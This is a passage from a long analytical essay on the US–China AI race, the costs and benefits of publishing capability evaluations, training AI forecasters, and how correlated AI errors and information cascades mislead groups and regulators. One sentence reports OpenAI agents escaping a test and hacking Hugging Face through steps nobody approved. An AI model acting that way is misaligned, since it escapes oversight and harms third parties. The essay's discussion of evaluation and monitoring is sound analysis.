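Governments saw the same evidence but responded differently. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which treated the essay's warning about shared danger as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. That suspicion was easier to hold because Amodei ran one of the leading American companies and wanted to preserve the American lead.

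Trump acknowledged the risk at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying that superintelligence had "some bad elements" and that people had to be very careful in managing them. He then said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He had heard about value, position and risk, and he gave the first two more weight. He may think the risk is small, or he may think it is serious but doubt that China would hold back. The policy would look much the same in either case.

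Trump's government has still taken some steps. In September he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Amodei says the steps it recommends are similar to his earlier proposal for evaluators to work inside each laboratory with the access of an employee. The United States and China also agreed that month to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

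Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Ten days later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

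None of these measures requires either country to slow down. An incident channel makes accidents less likely to turn into wars, and better testing makes each country's own systems safer, so a government determined to win could want both. The two countries also had other reasons to be friendly. They had extended a trade truce only until January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes farm exports and tariffs as easier to discuss than chips.

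Competition continued where relative position was at stake. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that Trump had put off tougher limits, saying that you don't want to insult China just before you get there. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count by Tom's Hardware. They made those plans before the Hugging Face attack, so the figure shows how strong the race already was, not how they responded to the attack.

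Amodei wants to slow the race without leaving it. In his second essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Better information about the American lead over China could support restraint. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and sometimes steal secrets. If this saves them about six months, and American laboratories held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the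 gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would reduce the American lead more, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

If the American government knows only that Chinese laboratories are half a year behind, it may conclude that it can't lose even a month. If it also knows that they are that close largely because they follow American releases, it has less to fear from slowing down. This estimate of Chinese dependence could be wrong, and it would no longer hold if a Chinese laboratory found its own way forward. It would also show Chinese officials how much they depend on American releases and give them a reason to end that dependence.

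## How work on better reasoning could speed up AI development

Work on collective reasoning could bring dangerous AI systems closer even if it persuaded nobody to race to build them. A published finding about what AI can do may attract investment, and developers may use the test behind it as a target. An AI system that learns to forecast elections may also get better at other kinds of judgement, perhaps including judging which experiments would lead to a stronger AI.

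### The price of a lost day

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped start the evaluation group now called METR, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that it was safer to publicise what language models could do. Some others who worried about AI thought it safer not to. Christiano wanted evaluators to publish their test tasks, their results and detailed accounts of what models did well and badly. He argued that developers who underestimate a system may guard it too weakly, or assume that it can't detect when it is being tested. He also thought governments would respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities unless a major accident came first. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He saw faster AI development as the main drawback, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits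 were 5 to 10 times larger than that harm.

He had several reasons for thinking the harm was small. The people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that extra enthusiasm would add little. They also knew the models well from working with them, so published results mostly informed outsiders. Some of the lost time would also be regained later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements.

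Christiano estimated this effect for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking many steps on their own. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day once AI systems were very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because far more people would be working on the risks and could study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

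Each day of acceleration loses one day now and regains a fraction *r* of a day later. If a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net change is equivalent to *rv* − 1 days now. The gain offsets the loss when *rv* = 1.

| Share of the day recovered | Net effect if later days are worth twice as much | Value of a later day needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses 1 day | No value is high enough |
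| 0.5 | Breaks even | 2 |
| 0.9 | Gains 0.8 of a day | 1.11 |

Christiano thought the middle case would probably be a good trade, since later days might be worth much more than double. But he noted that the share recovered could also be negative. Speeding up every kind of progress by a day must bring powerful AI exactly one day closer, so the average share recovered across all areas is zero. If the share is positive in neglected areas, it must be negative in others, and he counted making more and better chips among those.

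Christiano's guesses don't quite fit together, because the benefits can't be 5 times a harm of zero. The likely reason is that the half-day figure was for agents, while the ratio of 5 to 10 was for capability information in general, and he thought that acceleration in general still did some harm. Suppose, for example, that general acceleration gives back 0.3 of each lost day. The net harm is then 0.4 of a day for each day lost, and benefits 5 times as large are worth 2 days. If no time came back, the harm would rise only to 1 day, so sharing would still be worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if each day of acceleration also took away more than half a day later. The case for sharing therefore depends less on how much time comes back than on the size of the benefits, which Christiano said were hard to quantify.

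### What has changed since 2023

These numbers were guesses about 2023, and the same reasoning gives less reassuring answers now. Time lost to faster progress is regained through slower progress later when an area has been neglected. But AI companies now sell agents as products and use them to write their own software, so fewer easy improvements remain. The four large technology companies that planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 spent roughly $150 billion in 2023. Buying existing chips leaves fewer for later, which fits Christiano's argument, but paying for new chip factories adds lasting capacity and so speeds up later progress too.

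It is hard to say how much of this money came in because of published evaluations, since investors could also see how many people were using the products and how much rival companies were spending. The growth fits equally well with Christiano's view that enthusiasts needed no persuading and with the view that every public success brought in more money.

Events have given more support to his guess that later time would be worth more. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that companies will now act on test results, and Amodei values extra time more than he did in 2023. Governments have acted less on the evidence.

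But if later time is worth more, accepting acceleration today becomes harder to justify. Suppose a day in 2026 is worth two in 2023. Someone who sped up AI by a day in 2023 and got half a day back in 2026 broke even. Someone who speeds it up by a day in 2026 gives up one of the more valuable days, and getting half a day back later makes up for that only if days have doubled in value again. Christiano did expect the value of time for policy to double several more times, but if superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, there may not be time for many doublings. Once the value stops rising, *v* is 1, and speeding up AI by a day is a net loss unless the whole day is recovered later.

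Another of his premises is weaker now. He had in mind agents that worked through steps people could read and would approve of, which made them seem an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Developers now often train agents on the results of their whole sequence of actions, which is closer to the kind of optimisation he distrusted. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face took steps that nobody had approved.

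The benefits of publishing may also have changed. Christiano expected public findings to matter most in the few years after 2023, when AI was most likely to take people by surprise, and less once the dangers became obvious. But Anthropic kept Mythos back for months, and outsiders can't learn about an unreleased model by trying it themselves. Findings about such models may now be more useful than another score for a product anyone can buy.

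### When a test becomes a target

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way to score the answers. Developers can benefit from one without training on it. They train two versions of a model using different methods, see which scores higher, and keep the method that produced it. If a computer can mark the answers, they can also write similar tasks and reward a model for solving them. Evaluators may design a test to show the public what AI can't do, and developers may then use it to decide what to work on next.

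The best-known case is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after that report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

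Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. If OpenAI kept that promise, training on the problems did not inflate its score. But the promise did not prevent OpenAI from using the problems to choose between training methods, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so or whether this sped up its work. The benchmark also helped the public. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. It differed from the version OpenAI had tested and used less computing power, but without Epoch's test, people might have assumed they were getting the version that had scored 25%.

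Evaluators also take their skills with them when they change jobs. In April 2025, Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced a company called Mechanize. It planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for AI, with the stated aim of automating the whole economy. Experience in measuring what AI can't yet do is useful for designing the tasks that would teach it. But the three founders wanted automation to happen and might have joined or started an AI company even if Epoch had never existed, so it's unclear from this case how much their experience as evaluators sped up AI development.

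Evaluators can reply that without public tests, developers would write private ones, so outsiders would know less and development would be almost as fast. This argument is persuasive for tasks with obvious commercial value, such as programming. It is weaker for a test that hundreds of specialists helped to write, which a single company might not have organised. Evaluators can also publish results without fully explaining how they got them. In August 2023, Christiano's former colleagues described their tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents they had built. Christiano thought they should eventually share much more.

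Forecasting tests have the same problem in a milder form. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) offers $175,000 a year in prizes to builders of forecasting bots, and says developers can't train directly on its benchmark because nobody knows the answers yet. This makes the scores trustworthy, but developers can still train on similar older questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past prediction-market events so that researchers can compare AI forecasters using only the information available at the time. It was released in September for both testing and training, and by October another paper had used it to train a better forecaster.

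### How an AI system learns to forecast

Training a forecaster requires thousands of questions whose answers are known to the trainers but absent from the model's training data. Events that happened after that data was collected can supply them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, created such questions from past news. One model used about 248,000 articles to write some 745,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Another model discarded unclear questions and removed clues, because over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers. About 52,000 questions remained. Training on questions with the clues left in made the model worse at forecasting.

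The model answers each question and gives a probability, *q*, that its answer is right. It scores 1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. Its average score is highest when *q* matches its actual chance of being right. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% scores 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36. Reporting 90% scores 0.99 or −0.81, and the average falls to 0.27.

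The model then tries each question several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the reasoning behind the attempts that score better. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses four attempts per event and compares each with their average. The choice of reward matters a lot. Chandak and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for correct answers became badly overconfident, while one rewarded only by the formula above answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because an unlikely guess earned so little even when it was correct. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

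Newer systems also learn to find the evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the October paper that used Forecast-Dojo, had a model forecast each of 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket on several dates before the outcome was known, using only news published by each date. The paper measured error with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Giving every outcome an equal chance scored 0.771 on the test questions. The model scored 0.731 before training and 0.626 afterwards, because it found better evidence and also turned evidence into better probabilities.

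Such training no longer costs much. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small, freely available model on about 2,100 resolved questions. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, which is effectively a tie. The small model cost about 5% as much to run. Training also cut its search attempts from 3.8 per question to 2.25.

### How accurate the forecasters are

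The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on the sort of questions used in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had given November as the most likely date for parity.

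Warren Hatch is chief executive of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he objects that the human forecasts in this comparison are two years old and answer completely different questions from those the AI systems now face. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

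Direct contests avoid that problem. In a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, a margin that was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasters on Metaculus had given this a 15% chance in July, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The same post describes buying a forecast about the common cold that took five minutes and cost $8.

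Prediction markets still outperform AI models in some tests. All 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* did worse than the markets had at the time, although research tools helped every model.

There is less evidence that AI systems can forecast well on the questions that matter most for the AI transition. A government deciding whether to require safety tests would want to know what the requirement would change, possibly over decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before the post, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, and that nobody has shown that their skill extends to long-term questions. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. One failure the post lists is their forecast, in the summer of 2026, of only a 5% chance that AI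 would solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem that year. Training on resolved questions could therefore make AI systems more useful to developers before it enables them to give governments reliable advice about AI.

### From judging events to judging research

A model that learned only to predict news would do little to speed up AI development, but there is some evidence that forecasting training has wider benefits. After this training, Chandak and colleagues' model gave better-calibrated answers on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. That would help in research, because a well-calibrated AI agent could check its work when its confidence is low instead of building on a mistake. But better calibration doesn't mean the model could solve harder problems.

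Training can change a model's reasoning as well as its scores. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), the share of answers using an explicit forecasting model, as judged by an automated evaluator, rose from 25% to 96% after training. The change was on forecasting questions, so it may be less impressive than it sounds. Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model for one outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If an event with a 30% chance happens, a model that confidently predicted it for bad reasons will get a higher reward than one that weighed the evidence properly.

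Models that learn to predict the results of experiments are the clearest link to AI development. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from AI papers would perform better. GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding relevant papers, it was right 77% of the time. On 45 pairs about language processing, it got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22, about as many as guessing would. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact would have given 27, so the model's lead over the most skilled people was small.

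A much smaller model can learn the same skill. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public benchmark rankings. Their trained model picked the better-performing idea in a pair 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Old benchmark results thus served as training data for research judgement.

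Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas and can test only one from each pair. Choosing at random, it would test the better idea about 50 times. With a model that was right 77% of the time, it would do so about 77 times. Research would speed up by much less than that, because the laboratory would still have to run the experiments and might lack the chips. Published ideas have also already passed some selection, and when Wen and colleagues tried their system on unpublished ideas, some of them written by AI, its accuracy fell to 63.6%. Even so, the goal of both papers is faster AI research, and a laboratory that generates hundreds of ideas automatically would have an obvious use for a way to rank them before testing.

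None of this shows that practice at forecasting elections and wars makes a model a better AI researcher. Both research models were trained on the results of AI experiments, and Wen and colleagues found that leading general-purpose models performed close to chance without that training. If forecasting the news improved research judgement much, strong general forecasters should also predict experiments well, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

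A group that builds AI forecasters for the public is unlikely to bring better forecasting forward by much, because AI companies would do similar work anyway. xAI and Google DeepMind already enter ForecastBench, and traders will pay for accurate predictions. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that forecasting will improve quickly as AI automates more research, because forecasters can check their answers against events, and says that investors are probably already willing to fund it. However, a group that publishes its data, code and models, as Chandak and colleagues did, makes them available to every AI developer. It could avoid the best-documented risk by leaving questions about the results of machine-learning experiments out of its training data. The public would lose little, since voters and officials rarely need to know which of two training methods will score higher.

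## How well-informed groups agree on a wrong answer

If AI forecasters become cheap and accurate, many people will consult the same few, which can make a group's average estimate worse even as each member's estimate improves. Suppose 100 analysts each estimate when a rival state will build a certain AI system, and each is typically wrong by 10 months. They work separately, so the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, and the average of their estimates is typically wrong by 3.3 months. Then they all start using the same accurate AI forecaster. Each analyst's typical error falls to 6 months, but the correlation rises to 0.9 because they now share the forecaster's mistakes. Their average is now typically wrong by 5.7 months.

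### Counting independent opinions

Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Errors that everyone shares can't cancel. If each of *n* estimates has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*. Comparing the two expressions shows that *n* correlated forecasters are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 2, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

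Their agreement would still look like strong evidence. If each estimate is typically off by 10 months, the hundred estimates will scatter around their average by about 7 months. An observer who assumed the errors were independent would divide 7 by the square root of 100 and expect the average to be within about 0.7 months of the truth. The average's typical error is 7.1 months, ten times as large. The shared part of the error moves every estimate the same way, so it adds nothing to the scatter.

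### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and design.

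People who get a question wrong often choose the same tempting answer, so random choice is a low bar for judging how often models make the same mistake. Shared mistakes also limit what anyone gains by consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

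Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around an average, so averaging them reduced that variation. But the average was wrong, and other models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation between the models' errors was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions.

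Developers often use AI models as judges to decide which of two answers is better, which helps to train or test other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly such judges' errors are correlated. Ten judges built from small models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

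Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because every good judge would be marked wrong on the same mislabelled items. If 3% of the key were wrong, judges that otherwise made independent errors about 5% of the time would seem to be wrong 8% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.36. But on a second dataset, where the same three models were right only 71% of the time, the correlation was 0.60. About a fifth of that key would have to be wrong for labelling mistakes alone to produce that correlation.

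Adding different judges makes a group more independent, but it improves accuracy little if the new judges are often wrong. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies were still more accurate by themselves, at 93.3%.

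The best evidence on forecasts comes from older models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This correlation is hard to interpret because each error is the gap between the forecast and what happened. If three forecasters correctly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three are off by 90 points, though none made a mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared fault.

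Spiro found no sign that this lean had spread to the human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT came out. However, the test covered only 179 questions and had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy them. People have more reason to copy today's AI forecasters, which roughly match the best humans on tournament questions.

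### When everyone uses the same ranking

A shared tool can make a group's decisions worse even if it is more accurate than anyone's own judgement. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for two firms that hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

For example, two laboratories might each want to hire one of three safety researchers, only one of whom is good. A laboratory's own staff rank the good researcher first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An AI tool does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. If both laboratories rely on their own staff, the first to choose hires the good researcher 60% of the time. When it fails, the second laboratory's staff, who rank the candidates independently, pick the good researcher from the remaining two 70% of the time. One of the laboratories therefore hires the good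 researcher 88% of the time. If both use the tool, they hire its top two candidates, which include the good researcher only 85% of the time.

Each laboratory still does better by switching to the tool. If its rival uses its own staff, switching raises its chance of hiring the good researcher from 44% to 50.5%. If its rival uses the tool, switching raises the chance from 40.5% to 42.5%. But once both have switched, each has a 42.5% chance, down from 44% when neither had. In this example, the tool would have to rank the good researcher first more than 76% of the time for the laboratories to do better when both use it than when neither does.

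The loss here is small, and may usually be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk", though it leaves open how much harm monoculture does in other models. The harm to individuals could be larger. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to choose a quarter of the applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the agreement was a mistake.

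Competition causes the switch in the hiring example. Two charities that only wanted someone to fund the right project could agree to use different rankings.

### How a cascade starts

People can also reach the same wrong answer by copying one another's conclusions. Suppose several national safety agencies, one after another, test the same AI model and publicly declare it safe or unsafe. Each agency's private test is right 70% of the time, and before any testing the model is considered equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The model is in fact unsafe.

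1. The first agency has only its own test to go on, so it announces that result.
2. The second agency compares the first verdict with its own test. If they conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and it goes with its own test. Its verdict therefore also reveals its test result.
3. Suppose the first two both said "safe". The third agency may have a test that says "unsafe", but two tests outweigh one, so it says "safe" as well.
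4. The fourth agency knows that the third would have said "safe" whatever its test showed. It learns nothing from the third verdict, faces the same choice and says "safe" too. So does every agency after it.

Suppose several agencies investigate the same question and announce their verdicts in turn, each after running an independent test that is right 70% of the time. If the first two tests agree, later agencies have reason to follow those verdicts even when their own tests disagree. Economists call this an information cascade. The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again with the third agency. About 16% of such groups therefore settle on the wrong verdict, however many agencies they include. If 101 agencies voted before hearing from one another, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000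 times.

Every agency in the line reasons correctly. Zollman (2025) points out in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that listening to earlier verdicts makes each person more accurate but the group less accurate. In laboratory versions of this setup, groups waste much of their information, roughly as the theory predicts. Individual behaviour fits the theory less closely. Some people follow their own evidence against the crowd, which helps everyone after them, but people also give weight to late verdicts that only copy earlier ones.

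*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) notes that cascades can be fragile. In the example, a hundred verdicts may rest on two tests, so one much better test should be enough to overturn them. However, Zollman describes an experiment in which such evidence did not always break the cascade.

The simplest remedy is for agencies to publish their test results as well as their verdicts, or to record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. An AI tool could prevent the cascade by collecting the underlying test results, but it would strengthen the cascade if it told each new agency only how many others had called the model safe.

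Even when people exchange opinions freely, a well-connected source can get too much weight. Suppose nine people each talk only to one central adviser, and all ten repeatedly average their own opinion with those they hear. The adviser's first opinion ends up with 36% of the total weight, instead of the 10% it would have if everyone counted equally. If the ten first opinions were independent and equally accurate, the group's final opinion would be less accurate than an equal average of just six of them. An AI system that millions of people consult is in a similar position, and the extra weight helps only if the system is accurate enough to justify it.

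### When researchers give up too early

Publishing all the evidence prevents a cascade, but a community may still stop collecting evidence too soon. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four hypothetical medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both tests give weak evidence that it is worse, with each result 1.5 times as likely if it were worse than if it were better.

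If all four researchers see both results, the most optimistic one's estimate falls from 66% to 46%, and the others' estimates end up lower still. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and since they can't learn anything about it by working on the old one, nobody discovers the mistake. This happens 16% of the time. If the optimist had seen only their own result, their estimate would have fallen only to 56%, and they would have run another test.

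Zollman then simulated communities of different sizes 10,000 times each. Researchers arranged in a ring, who heard only from their two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than those who heard from everybody, because misleading results from bad luck spread more slowly. The researchers in the ring also took much longer, since good evidence spread slowly too.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points once the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger communities and when researchers collected more data each round. With 100 researchers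 and Zollman's original success rates, full communication led to the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring led to the right answer 100% of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

In a 2025 survey, Zollman accepts that the value of maintaining different opinions depends on how hard the problem is. Research on controlling AI may sometimes be hard in the relevant way, with few groups testing a method, small experiments, and slight differences between methods. But there is rarely time for it to take a hundred times longer.

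Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than isolation. Researchers could require more data before abandoning a theory, or some could keep testing the less popular theory while everyone still sees all the results. In Zollman's example, a funder who paid a single researcher to keep testing the new treatment would have given the community a chance to correct its mistake.

### The pull of a public forecast

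People may rely too heavily on a public forecast even when they know exactly how accurate it is. In a 2002 model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, people want to be right about some fact but also want to act as others do, like investors who want to buy what others will soon be buying. Each person has a private signal about the fact, and everyone sees the same public signal. Because the public signal also helps them predict what others will do, people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

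The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each private one, and *r* the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people give it α/(α + (1 − *r*)β). Their average squared error is:

(α + (1 − *r*)²β) / (α + (1 − *r*)β)²

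In the model, one person's gain from matching others is someone else's loss, so the group as a whole benefits only from accuracy. Differentiating the expression with respect to α shows that a slightly more precise public signal increases the error only if:

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

Many people took this as an argument against openness by central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the condition is very hard to meet. The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when *r* is 3/4, and is zero or negative when *r* is 1/2 or less. Making the public signal more precise can therefore do harm only if it starts out less than an eighth as precise as each person's private signal. The table shows this worst case, with *r* at 3/4 and β at 1.

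| Public precision, relative to private | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 |

The table also shows that a public signal can be worse than none, up to a precision of 1/2. In general, people are better off without the signal if α/β is below 2*r* − 1. Svensson thought even this condition was unlikely to hold for a central bank, which can afford much better data than any one investor. It is probably also unlikely to hold for a good public forecaster of elections or prices. That is less certain for questions about AI, where staff at a laboratory may know far more about its next model than any outside forecaster.

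In a reply to Svensson also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions but added two qualifications. First, when matching others matters very much (an *r* of 0.95), a public signal must be at least 90% as precise as a private one to be worth having. Second, the original model assumes that public and private errors are independent, and they may not be if everyone has absorbed the same flawed conventional wisdom.

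In their example, a central bank can publish either a less accurate estimate with an independent error or a more accurate one that partly shares the public's existing mistake. In one version, the more accurate estimate has half the error variance of the other, but publishing it leaves people's decisions with an average squared error of 0.389, compared with 0.347 for the less accurate one. In other versions, the more accurate estimate leads to better decisions. Similarly, a less accurate AI forecaster with unusual sources might sometimes help the public more than a more accurate one that relies on the same sources as everyone else.

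### What a wrong consensus about AI could look like

Regulators could, for example, become falsely confident that AI systems are safe. A company might have one AI judge check its new model for dangerous behaviour, and an outside evaluator might use another. If each judge missed 8% of dangerous faults and their errors were independent, both would miss the same fault only 0.64% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, like those of the three leading judges, both would miss it about 4.8% of the time. A regulator that saw two clean reports might approve the model, and regulators in other countries might follow its verdict. This could happen even if every report were honest and each judge were better than the human reviewers it replaced.

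Allied governments could also become falsely confident that a rival state is about to build superintelligence. Several of them might ask similar AI forecasters how soon it will happen. Because the forecasters would draw on the same news articles and the same leaked test result, they could all estimate six months, and each government would treat the others' estimates as confirmation. American officials wrongly feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but they could suspect the air force of exaggerating the threat to get more missiles. Identical answers from several companies' models would seem much more impartial.

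The models that Spiro tested might have exaggerated the chance that a rival would succeed by a certain date, because they leaned towards answering "yes". But leading forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so a shared error could also lead a government to think its rival was years away from succeeding.

A government could falsely believe both that its own systems are safe and that its rival is close behind, which would give it strong reason to hurry. In the earlier game about value and risk, states that thought the prize was large and the danger small raced regardless of what they expected their rivals to do.

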